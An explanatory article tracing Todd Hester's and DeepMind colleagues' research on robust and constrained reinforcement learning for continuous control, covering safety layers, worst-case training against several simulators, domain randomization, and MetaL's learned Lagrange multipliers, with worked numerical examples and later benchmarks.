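# Todd Hester and DeepMind's robust and constrained reinforcement learning for continuous control

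## 2012 to 2019: Hester's route to the problem, and the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Programs that learn this way have reached superhuman play in board and video games and can make simulated robots walk. Companies have been much slower to use them to control real equipment. Todd Hester, a computer scientist who led an applied research team at the AI laboratory DeepMind, worked on the reasons for that delay. Between 2018 and 2021 his group published on two of those reasons. Controllers fail when the machine differs from the simulator they learned in, and they have to respect limits while they do their task.

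Suppose a controller has learned in a simulator how hard to push a cart so that the pole balanced on it stays upright. The pole on the real cart is somewhat longer, so it falls at a different rate, and the pushes that worked in the simulator now come too early or too hard. A walking robot has the same problem when a joint wears and its friction changes. The controller may also have to respect limits, such as keeping the cart from hitting the end of its track or a joint from turning faster than some speed. The problem is to train a controller that still works on a slightly different machine and stays within its limits there. A more accurate simulator would help, but some systems are too complex to model properly. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives data-centre cooling plants as an example.

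### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the cart, its position and speed, and the angle and rotation rate of the pole) and a set of actions (the force on the cart). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state. Wear in a joint can violate this assumption because it changes what happens next but is usually not included in the measured state.

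A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and in its discounted form it is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for a little over a third of its full value. Transitions can be random, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The usual aim is therefore to maximize the expected return, the average over those runs.

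To improve a policy, the agent needs some estimate of how good an action is beyond its immediate reward. It can get this from a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In an actor-critic algorithm, one neural network (the actor) chooses the actions and a second (the critic) estimates Q.

The critic learns from its own inconsistencies. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes the TD error (short for temporal difference):

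δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

If the critic's estimate of the return was 50 before the step, the reward was 1, the estimate at the next state is 52 and γ is 0.99, then δ = 1 + 51.48 − 50 = 2.48. The first estimate was therefore too low, and the algorithm changes the critic's parameters to shrink the square of that gap. Because the critic is a differentiable function of the action, the algorithm can also compute how to change the action slightly to raise the estimated return. It then adjusts the actor's parameters to move the actor's actions in that direction.

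Most of the algorithms in this line of work also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which they draw random batches for training. This lets them use each transition in many updates. However, much of the data comes from older versions of the policy, and the algorithm must be able to learn from it.

In continuous control, actions are real numbers, such as torques, velocities or valve settings. A program that plays a video game can score each of its dozen or so buttons and press the best one, but a torque has too many possible values to score each one, so the actor has to output the number directly. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm from 2015, works this way. D4PG, which appears in the later papers, is a refinement of it.

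### Limits as part of the problem

The simplest way to make an agent respect a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it crosses the line. Somebody then has to pick the size of the penalty. If it is too small, crossing the line pays; if it is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing at all. The constrained Markov decision process avoids the choice by keeping the two quantities apart. Each step yields a reward and also a cost, for instance 1 if a joint exceeded its speed limit and 0 if it did not. Writing J(π) for the expected return of a policy and C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is to

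maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ β

where β is the constraint threshold, the amount of violation that the designer allows. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, use this formulation with discounted costs and a single constraint. It extends to several constraints, each with its own cost and threshold, and the cost can also be an average per step or a plain total until the task ends.

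The constraint applies only to an expected value, so it is weaker than it looks. If β is 10 violations per episode, a policy that commits none in nine episodes and 100 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. That may be fine for energy use, but it plainly isn't for a robot arm working next to a person, where one would want a limit that holds in every state the robot visits.

### From robots and thermostats to DeepMind

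Hester came to these questions through work on robots and thermostats. His doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, finished in December 2012, presented TEXPLORE, a reinforcement learning algorithm for robots that have to learn from few samples and in real time, with noise and delays in their sensors and motors. He tested it on two robot platforms. At Nest Labs, the thermostat maker, he then developed software that learned a household's temperature schedule from the way people turned the dial. He also worked on a learned thermal model of the home that let the thermostat, for example, cool the house before electricity rates went up. On his home page, Hester says he next led DeepMind's London applied research team, twelve scientists and engineers who put machine learning into Google products and studied what prevented more of it from being used in them. Their work included recommender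 systems, maps, robotics and the cooling of Google's data centres. He still lists this as his current job, but the newest papers on his home page date from 2019. The newest publications on the *Todd Hester* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, are from 2021, and one of them is on predicting arrival times in Google Maps. It is unclear where he works now.

### A layer that corrects unsafe actions

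In January 2018 Hester and five colleagues proposed a way to enforce strict limits in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham et al., 2018). They wanted no violations in any state, during or after learning. Their examples of quantities to limit were the temperatures and pressures in a cooling plant, the angles and torques of a robot, and a vehicle's distance from obstacles. A penalty in the reward cannot prevent all violations, because the agent has to violate a limit many times before it learns from the penalty.

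Their method has two parts. The first is a prediction of what an action will do to the quantity that must stay within its limit, which they call a safety signal. Let c be the signal now, say a temperature, and let a be the action, a list of numbers. They approximate the signal one step later as

next signal ≈ c + g(s)·a

where g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each component of the action, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A small neural network computes g from the state. So the sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, while the effect of the action in any given state is a straight line. Dalal and colleagues fit the network to recorded steps by minimizing the squared gap between the predicted signal and the one that followed. They need only the state, the action and the next state. Nobody has to know why the operator or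 the old control software chose that action, which is useful, because in a real plant often nobody can write that down.

The second part, the safety layer, sits between the policy and the machine. The policy proposes an action a₀. If the predicted signal stays at or below the limit L, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer replaces it with the nearest action whose predicted signal meets the limit. "Nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance, and because the model is linear in the action the answer takes two lines:

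λ = max(0, (c + g·a₀ − L) / (g·g))

a = a₀ − λg

Changing the action at right angles to g does not change the predicted signal, so the smallest useful correction is along −g. Setting the predicted signal equal to L and solving for λ determines the size of the correction. With several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies the correction with the largest. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which the layer calculates from a formula at every step. In later papers, the algorithm instead learns a Lagrange multiplier over the whole of training.

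In an invented example, a room is at 78 degrees and its limit is 80. Two controls have sensitivities of 3 and 4 degrees per unit, and the policy proposes settings of 0.4 and 0.5. The predicted temperature is 78 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 81.2, which is 1.2 degrees too high. Dividing this excess by g·g = 9 + 16 = 25 gives λ = 0.048, and the corrected settings are 0.256 and 0.308. These settings bring the predicted temperature to exactly 80. The second control's setting changes more because it has more influence on the temperature.

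Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent sets a ball's velocity to steer it toward a moving target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires thrusters to fly a spaceship to a target, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ends the episode. For each task, they first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and fitted the safety model to them (a network with ten hidden neurons sufficed), then trained DDPG with the layer. They ran an evaluation episode after each training episode. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation for any of the ten random seeds on any of the four tasks.

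They compared the layer with DDPG that had a penalty near the boundary, trying six widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in violations, and no width was best across tasks. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, where the only reward is 1,000 points for reaching the target, only DDPG with the layer learned the task. The other versions kept crashing before they found anything useful to learn from.

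Zero violations is an impressive result, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that some action always satisfies the limit. The second is that at most one limit binds at a time. This is reasonable for an agent avoiding walls, since one wall is usually the closest, but a plant in which temperature and pressure reach their limits together would need a joint model of the two. The third is that actions show their effect within one or a few steps. A spaceship has momentum, so a correction at the wall comes too late. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limit a little inside the real boundary. In the ball task, the allowed region runs from 0 to 1, but the layer starts to intervene at 0.1 and 0.9. A system whose mistakes take an hour to appear would need a much larger margin or a different method.

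The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes used to collect data, which could run into a boundary and end there. On real equipment, the data would have to come from the existing controller, and a careful controller explores very little. This could matter a good deal, because when Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed throughout each recorded episode, the safety layer worked less well even though the fitted model was more accurate on its own data.

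The sensitivities g also reflect the machine's condition when the data was recorded. Updating the model during training brought no benefit in these experiments, but nothing in the simulated tasks wore out. If a pump loses efficiency, the true sensitivities change, and an action that the layer has corrected to reach exactly 80 degrees may produce 82. A method for keeping within limits is therefore also affected by the other problem, differences between the machine and its model.

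### Nine obstacles to real-world use

The following year Hester and two colleagues placed both problems in a longer list. Hester and his doctoral supervisor Peter Stone had earlier named four difficulties for reinforcement learning on robots: few samples, many continuous dimensions, delays, and the need to act in real time. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester kept all four and added five, drawing on systems that range from thermostats to recommender systems. In the order of their paper, the challenges are:

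1. training from the fixed logs of some other controller;
2. learning on the real system from limited samples;
3. states and actions with many continuous dimensions;
4. "Safety constraints that should never or at least rarely be violated";
5. systems that the agent can observe only in part, which one may also treat as "non-stationary or stochastic";
6. reward functions that nobody has fully specified, that combine several objectives, or that must take account of risk;
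7. operators who want policies and actions they can understand;
8. choosing actions in real time, at the speed the system demands;
9. large or unknown delays in actuators, sensors or rewards.

The fourth and fifth are among the additions. The fourth covers two quite different engineering problems, because "never" calls for something like the safety layer and "rarely" fits a threshold on expected cost. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use the second form, a constrained Markov decision process, and recommend counting violations separately for each constraint, since a single total would hide which limit the agent breaks. They also note that logs of a working system contain hardly any violations, and that operators often take the limits so much for granted that they never specify them. Where small violations are tolerable, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest learning policies for a range of thresholds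 and letting the user compare the trade-offs before choosing one.

In 2018, Dalal and colleagues assumed that a real plant has a conservative fallback controller that takes over near the limit, and they saw rarer takeovers as one benefit of their layer. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are stricter. They accept that a fallback may exist but hold that the learned policy should not count on it. This seems the better standard for judging a policy, though a plant operator would surely want the fallback anyway.

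The fifth challenge is that sensors do not show everything that matters, such as the wear on each motor or the build-up inside each pipe. To the agent, a slowly degrading pump makes the world seem non-stationary, meaning that its rules drift, and a fleet of robots that each behave a little differently makes it seem more stochastic, or random. The remedies that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues review include domain randomization, which trains a single agent on many altered simulators, and identifying the present machine while running it and adapting the policy. Another is the robust Markov decision process, in which the designer chooses a group of altered dynamics, called an uncertainty set, and the agent maximizes its expected return under the worst of them. They note that the resulting policies tend to be too cautious.

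They proposed a simulated humanoid as a test bed. It has to walk within limits on its joint angles, joint speeds and the force of its feet on the ground, while its masses and frictions change between evaluation episodes. They wanted good performance under every change because a factory needs a controller that works on each of its robots, not just on average.

### Who wrote which paper

The papers that followed share many authors. Hester co-wrote the 2018 safety-layer paper, the 2019 list of challenges, and the list's long journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, in which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021) turned the challenges into a public suite of test environments. He also co-wrote *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, in which Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained agents against the worst of several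 simulators. "Model misspecification" covers the case of training in one environment and running in another with different dynamics. ML Anthology's *Hester, Todd* page lists this paper under the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, with Yuanyuan Shi and Jackie Kay as additional authors.

Hester did not co-write two papers from October 2020 that are closely connected to his work. The meta-gradient paper, by Dan Calian, Daniel Mankowitz, Tom Zahavy, Zhongwen Xu, Junhyuk Oh, Nir Levine and Timothy Mann, deals with constraints that may be impossible to meet. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, by Mankowitz, Calian and six others, deals with robustness and constraints together. Mankowitz and Mann co-wrote both, as well as the robustness paper. Calian and colleagues cite the nine challenges as the source of their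 problem, and both groups ran their experiments on the suite that grew out of those challenges.

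## 2019 to 2020: training against the worst of several simulators

Mankowitz and colleagues posted the first version of their robustness paper in June 2019. The longer 2020 conference version adds a simulated robotic hand and an experiment with dynamics learned from data. In both versions, the agent acts in a single simulator. Each time the algorithm updates the critic, it also computes where the same action would have led in several altered simulators and learns from the worst of those outcomes.

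### Worst-case returns

In a robust Markov decision process, the uncertainty set P contains several possible distributions over the next state for every state s and action a. In the cart-and-pole task, each could come from a different pole length. The quantity to maximize is the lowest expected return over the set:

J_R(π) = min over p in P of E_p[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose that one policy scores 900, 800 and 300 under three pole lengths, and another scores 700, 650 and 600. The first has the higher average (667 against 650), but the second does better on the robust objective because its worst score is 600 rather than 300.

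Testing every candidate policy on whole episodes under every member of the set would be slow. Mankowitz and colleagues rely instead on a standard assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst dynamics in one state place no restriction on the worst dynamics in another. It allows an algorithm to compute the robust value one step at a time:

Q_R(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[V_R(s′)]

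where V_R(s′) is the robust value of the next state under the policy.

Rectangularity makes the agent too cautious. A real pole keeps one length for the whole episode, but rectangularity lets the length change at every step to whichever is worse for the agent. The robust value can therefore be lower than the return under any single pole in the set. Mankowitz and colleagues offer soft-robust training as a less conservative alternative, which uses an average instead of the minimum. However, it still averages afresh at every step, as if the pole were swapped for a randomly chosen one each time.

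### One change to the critic

They modified Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), which DeepMind researchers published in 2018. MPO is an actor-critic algorithm with a replay buffer, and it alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

MPO evaluates the policy by training the critic to minimize the squared TD error. It estimates the next state's value with a target network, an older copy of the critic that is refreshed at intervals, so that the target does not change with every update.

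To improve the policy, MPO draws states from the buffer, samples actions from the current policy in each state (15 in these experiments), and forms a better distribution over actions:

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/η)

If two actions are equally likely under the current policy and have estimated returns of 52 and 50, then at η = 2 the better one gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other. MPO chooses η so that q stays within a fixed distance of the current policy, then trains the actor to reproduce the weighted actions by ordinary supervised learning.

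Robust MPO leaves the improvement step alone and changes only the critic's target. Say the uncertainty set consists of three simulators, the first of which is the nominal environment. Starting from the same state and taking the same action, they reach the next states s′₁, s′₂ and s′₃. The possible targets are:

- ordinary: r + γQ(s′₁, π(s′₁))
- robust: r + γ · the smallest of the three values Q(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ))
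- soft-robust: r + γ · the average of the three values

For example, a step might have a reward of 1, a discount of 0.99, and next-state values of 90 with the nominal pole and 70 and 40 with two longer ones. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, the robust target is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6, and the soft-robust target is 1 + 0.99 × 66.7 = 67.0. If the critic's current estimate is 60, ordinary training raises it and robust training lowers it, even though both use the same step from the same simulator. The improvement step weights actions by these estimates, so actions that would go badly with a longer pole lose weight.

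The same change can be made to any algorithm that learns a critic. Mankowitz and colleagues also made it to Stochastic Value Gradients, which uses the critic's gradient to update the actor. The robust and soft-robust versions clearly outperformed the original on a cart-pole task and a pendulum task.

In most of their experiments, all the agents also receive a small penalty for moving away from their previous policy. This "entropy regularization" is meant to encourage exploration and keep the policy from settling too early. It did not hurt performance on average, and it helped considerably on one task, a running cheetah. Because the non-robust agent receives the same penalty, it does not bias the comparison.

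A practical drawback is that the method needs several simulators that can start from exactly the same state. This is easy in software, but nobody can put three real robots into the same posture, at the same joint speeds, for every step of training.

### What the theorem guarantees

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that repeated robust updates converge to a single answer. Let T be one update of the values of all states under a fixed policy, and let U and V be any two lists of such values. Then

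‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ‖U − V‖

where ‖U − V‖ is the largest difference between the lists in any state. With γ = 0.99, two lists that differ by at most 10 points will differ by at most 9.9 after one update and by at most 3.7 after a hundred. The starting estimates therefore do not matter in the long run. Taking a minimum does not spoil this property, because if no value in a list changes by more than some amount, the smallest value does not either. The soft-robust update has the same property.

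The proof treats the value function as a list with one entry per state, and every update as exact. A neural network covers a continuum of states with shared parameters, so correcting the estimate in one state shifts the estimates in others. A corollary allows for an error of up to ε in each update and bounds the loss that remains after many updates by

2γε / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800ε. The simulated control tasks in the paper give a reward of at most 1 per step, so no discounted return can exceed 100, yet an error of only 0.01 per update gives a bound of 198. The theorem shows that approximating the robust update is sound, but experiments are needed to test whether a network approximates it well enough.

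### Tests on simulated machines

The main experiments use nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated machines that balance poles, swing up pendulums, hop, walk and run. In each task, Mankowitz and colleagues varied one physical property. They chose three values by hand for the uncertainty set and three others for testing. All agents acted in the nominal environment, which had the smallest of the training values, for 30,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. These are the values for five of the nine tasks and for the robotic hand:

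| Task and property | Training values | Held-out test values |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balance, pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Pendulum swing-up, ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Cheetah run, torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Walker walk, thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
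| Shadow hand, half the cube's width (m) | 0.025, 0.022, 0.02 | 0.021, 0.018, 0.015 |

The robust agent earned a higher average return than the non-robust one on the held-out machines in all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the non-robust one on every task except the cheetah, but it did not outperform the robust agent. The paper shows most results as bar charts, so the sizes of these gaps can only be read approximately. In the walking task, the robust agent learned to drag one leg, while the non-robust agent walked with a regular gait.

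In the Shadow hand task, a simulated robotic hand has to turn a cube to a given orientation. The task is much larger, with 79 numbers in the state and 20 in the action. Mankowitz and colleagues trained for 6,000 episodes of about ten seconds each, again five times. The robust agent did better than the non-robust one, and its lead grew as the cubes got smaller.

Of the 30 held-out test values, 26 lie outside the training range, some of them far outside. The 2.0 m pole (between the training lengths of 0.5 and 2.1 m), two of the swing-up lengths and the largest test cube lie within it. The cheetah's test torsos are shorter than the nominal one, whereas the training alterations made the torso longer. This may be why soft-robust training failed on the cheetah, though it doesn't explain why the robust agent succeeded.

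The choice of nominal environment matters more. In every task but the cheetah, the non-robust agent trained at the end of the range of training values farthest from the test values. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal pole length in cart-pole balance to the middle or top of that range, all three agents performed about equally well. On the pendulum, where the middle value was still far from the test values, the robust agent kept a large lead. So an engineer who can choose a nominal simulator close to the real machine should expect less benefit from robust training than the main results suggest.

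In a finer series of tests, with environments increasingly different from the nominal one, soft-robust training did best for small changes and robust training for large ones. Neither method lost much performance in the nominal environment.

The robust agent sees three next states for every step, so Mankowitz and colleagues also considered whether it benefits just from having more data. They trained the non-robust agent for three times as many episodes. It did not improve, and sometimes it got worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment. This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but it doesn't test the effect of more varied data, because all the extra episodes came from the nominal simulator.

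Performance clearly depended on which values were in the uncertainty set. For the pendulum, the researchers replaced the largest training value, 1.4, with 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0 and tested on 1.5 to 1.7. (The paper calls these values masses in one place and lengths in another.) Performance rose as the training value approached the test values. In cart-pole balance, with test poles of 2.0 to 2.3 m, performance was nearly perfect when the longest training pole was close to those lengths. It fell when that pole was 3.5 m, though the robust agent still beat the non-robust one. The designer therefore has to guess roughly what the real machine will be like, because a set that misses it gives less protection and one that extends far beyond it lowers performance.

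In a final experiment, Mankowitz and colleagues tried to replace that guess with data. A company with many similar robots or cooling units has logs from each, and each unit behaves slightly differently. They imitated this situation by recording data from simulated cart-poles with different pole lengths and pendulums with different masses. They then fitted a model of the dynamics to each machine's data and used the models as the uncertainty set. With 100 data points per machine, the models were too inaccurate to be useful. With more data, the agent outperformed one trained with the true simulators, especially on the most altered machines. With up to a million points, its performance fell back to that agent's level. They hypothesize that slightly wrong models surround each true next state with a small region of harder cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. This is the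 most practical result in the paper because learned models would also remove the need for several simulators that start from the same state. However, the experiment covers only two tasks, and its data came from simulators.

### Domain randomization

The obvious alternative is domain randomization, which draws new physical properties, such as masses and frictions, before each episode and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The aim is a good average return over the whole range of properties.

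Domain randomization resembles soft-robust training. Mankowitz and colleagues say the difference is that domain randomization averages the TD errors from different simulators, while soft-robust training averages the next-state values inside a single TD error. For one state and action, both give the same update. In the example above, with a current estimate of 60, the separate errors are 30.1, 10.3 and −19.4, which average 7.0. The soft-robust error is 67.0 − 60, also 7.0.

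Domain randomization and soft-robust training differ in the experience the agent collects. Under domain randomization, the agent spends whole episodes with a long pole and becomes familiar with the states that result. Soft-robust training branches into the altered simulators for only one step, and the agent then continues in the nominal environment. The critic must therefore estimate the value of states such as s′₃ that the agent may rarely have visited, a weakness that robust training shares. However, every update takes all the altered simulators into account.

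Mankowitz and colleagues compared the robust agent with domain randomization on cart-pole balance and pendulum swing-up. When both methods used the same three alterations, the robust agent did much better on both tasks. On the pendulum, the team also gave domain randomization 100 alterations, and it improved but still did not overtake the robust agent with three. This is thin evidence for a general claim, because three fixed alterations are unusually few for a method that normally draws from continuous ranges, and the fairer test with 100 covers only one task.

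### Later benchmarks

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, ran a broader comparison on five simulated walking, running and standing-up tasks, with three physical properties varying at once and ten runs per method. All the methods build on TD3, a successor to DDPG. The strongest worst-case method was M2TD3, which trains a second network to find the physical properties that minimize the critic's estimate. Another, RARL, trains an adversary that pushes the robot with external forces. The scores below set plain TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1:

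| Method | Worst machine | Average over machines |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no robust training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |

M2TD3 scores best on the worst machine and domain randomization scores best on average, which are the measures they optimize. RARL scores below domain randomization on both. The ranking on the worst machine is uncertain because scores vary widely between runs (about ±1 for the worst-case scores of both leading methods). Still, the results agree with the 2020 result on worst cases, and they suggest that domain randomization is the better choice for a user who cares about average performance.

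*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of more than 60 tasks with disturbances to the agent's observations, its actions and the environment. Gu, Shi and colleagues found that existing robust algorithms often fall short even with only one kind of disturbance. Their experiments did not include domain randomization.

The newest large comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), favours domain randomization. It tested 14 robust methods, including domain randomization, and six standard ones under 220 altered conditions. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task, the robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but by only 5.1 under the strongest. In a separate test of one kind of change at a time, domain randomization did best when the dynamics changed. Its agents trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC),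 another algorithm with a replay buffer, and in most tasks the properties varied by only about 10% during training.

These scores are averages over conditions, which suits domain randomization, and the library does not contain M2TD3. Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 robustness paper but do not test its algorithm. Zouitine and colleagues do not test it either. The most similar algorithm in the library, RFQI, makes worst-case updates but learns from a fixed dataset. These benchmarks therefore do not directly retest the original claim that robust MPO beats domain randomization.

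Domain randomization also requires a choice of range. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, both without randomization and over four ranges. The narrowest range varied masses by 15% either way, and the widest ran from half to 1.8 times the nominal mass. The wider ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even when the wider ones included all the test machines. Robust training had already run into the same problem with the 3.5 m pole.

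### What real robots train with

Domain randomization has become the usual choice for real robots. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) calls it the standard way to make policies trained in simulation robust, and adds that worst-case approaches "might not scale well" to complex nonlinear systems. Domain randomization is usually paired with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns from fresh experience and can collect it in thousands of simulators at once. The two combine easily because each simulator only has to draw new properties when an episode begins, without returning to an earlier state and branching.

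*SafeGuard ASF* (2026), for example, describes a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, trained in 4,096 parallel simulators. Friction varied between 0.5 and 1.25, the mass of the robot's base by 15% and motor strength by 10%. The policy then ran on the robot. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with no further training on the hardware. In *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), joint properties vary by as much as 50% so that the designers don't have to model the motors before training.

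In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8 m tall humanoid with PPO, randomizing friction, motor properties, mass and centre of mass. Without any real-world fine-tuning, it ran 100 metres on an athletics track in about 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. The run shows that good average performance over a range of simulators can be enough for a very demanding task on a real machine. It doesn't show that randomization beats worst-case training, because they found in tests that much of the speed and agility came from the design of the network and the rewards.

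It still gives no guarantee for a machine outside that range, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, and too much variation can make a policy conservative even on the nominal robot. That text recommends first measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain.

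## 2020 to 2021: constraints that may be impossible to meet

Somebody has to set a controller's limits before the controller exists, and may set them wrongly. Calian and colleagues published MetaL, a method for tasks in which no policy can both do the job and meet the constraint threshold, at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. Hester did not co-write the paper, but three of his co-authors on the robustness paper did, and its experiments use the Real-World RL suite, which he co-wrote.

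### The suite and its constraints

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues introduced the suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020). They took four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid) and added options for delays, noise, changing physics and constraints. In a revised version, they cite MetaL and note that Hester did his part while at DeepMind, so he had probably left by then.

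Each constraint is a yes-or-no test applied at every step. The cart must stay within part of its track and below a maximum acceleration, and the pole must turn slowly when it is nearly upright. The walking robots must stay upright and have limits on the angles and speeds of their joints. The quadruped and the humanoid also have a limit on the force at their feet.

A "safety coefficient" between 0 and 1 sets how strict these tests are. Lower values are stricter, so the same behaviour causes more violations. The threshold β is set separately, so an experimenter can make a task impossible by lowering the coefficient without changing β. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents that ignored the constraints and counted the violations. The violations came in bursts, for example each time the cart swung back and forth.

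### A price that never stops rising

The usual way to train under a constraint is to turn it into a price. The algorithm looks for the policy π and the Lagrange multiplier λ that solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π of J(π) + λ(β − C(π))

where J is the expected return and C the expected cost. It alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − β))

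Here α is a step size. λ rises when violations exceed the threshold and falls when they are below it. If some policy can meet the threshold, λ should settle at a penalty just high enough to make the policy meet it. The 2018 safety layer, by contrast, limits every action.

If no policy can meet the threshold β, C − β stays positive and λ keeps rising. Suppose one policy has a return of 900 with 300 violations, another has a return of 200 with 250 violations, and the threshold is 200. Their penalized returns are 900 − 300λ and 200 − 250λ, so the second policy scores higher once λ exceeds 14. The agent then gives up 700 points of return to avoid 50 violations and still exceeds the threshold.

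Calian and colleagues argue that such thresholds are common in practice. A product manager may want to improve one measure without letting another drop by more than "approximately X%", where X is a guess. Using more energy than planned is wasteful but doesn't stop a machine from working. They therefore treat the limit as a soft constraint, penalizing violations but tolerating them.

### D4PG with a learned price

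MetaL builds on D4PG, which makes four changes to DDPG. Its targets use the rewards from several consecutive steps (five in these experiments) before relying on the critic's estimate. The critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of only their average. D4PG also samples some transitions from the replay buffer more often than others, and many copies of the agent can collect experience in parallel.

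To add a constraint, Calian and colleagues followed *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, and replaced the reward r with

r − λc

where c is 1 on a step that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The threshold does not appear in this shaped reward, since subtracting a constant wouldn't change which policy is best. It matters only in the update of λ. The result is reward-constrained D4PG, which the paper calls RC-D4PG. Its printed listing has the sign of the λ update reversed, which would make violations cheaper the more often they occur. This is presumably a misprint, because the listing for MetaL has the sign given above.

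### How MetaL adjusts the step size

MetaL learns how fast λ should move. It multiplies the step size by eᵐ, where m is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training:

λ′ = max(0, λ + αeᵐ(C − β))

The exponential keeps the step size positive. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Take a recorded episode's violations as the estimate of C and compute λ′.
2. Draw a batch of transitions and split it into a training part and a validation part.
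3. Update the critic and the actor on the training part, using the reward r − λ′c.
4. Compute the updated critic's squared TD error on the validation part, and change m in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

The last step uses a meta-gradient. The validation error depends on λ′, both directly and through the critic's update, and λ′ depends on m, so the chain rule gives the effect of m on the error. Theorem 1 of the paper states the result. With the signs collected and the symbols simplified, it is

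m′ = m + 2α_m · αeᵐ · (C − β) · c · δ · (1 − 2α_c G)

where δ is the TD error with the shaped reward, α_m and α_c are the learning rates of m and of the critic, and G is the product (entry by entry, then summed) of the critic's gradients before and after its update.

Take an invented case with β = 0.1, C = 0.3, α = 0.01 and m = 0. If λ was 0.498, the new value is 0.498 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.5. On a validation step that violates the constraint, let the reward be 0.9 and the discounted estimate at the next state 39.6. The target is then 0.9 − 0.5 + 39.6 = 40. If the critic's estimate is 38, δ is 2. With α_m = 0.1 and a last factor of 0.8, m changes by

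2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.00064

and the step size grows by 0.064%. If the critic's estimate had been 42, δ would be −2 and the step size would shrink by the same proportion, even though the agent violates the constraint exactly as often.

So while violations exceed the threshold, the sign of δ(1 − 2α_c G) decides whether the step size grows. The factor in parentheses is positive unless the critic's gradients are very large (with the critic's learning rate of 0.0001, G would have to exceed 5,000), so the sign is usually that of the TD error, δ. When δ is positive, the critic's estimate is below the target. A higher λ lowers the target on violating steps, which narrows the gap, so m rises. When the estimate is above the target, a higher λ would widen the gap, so m falls.

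The designer chooses β, but once violations exceed β, prediction error determines how much return the agent gives up to get closer to it. No part of the algorithm specifies whether the extra return is worth the extra violations.

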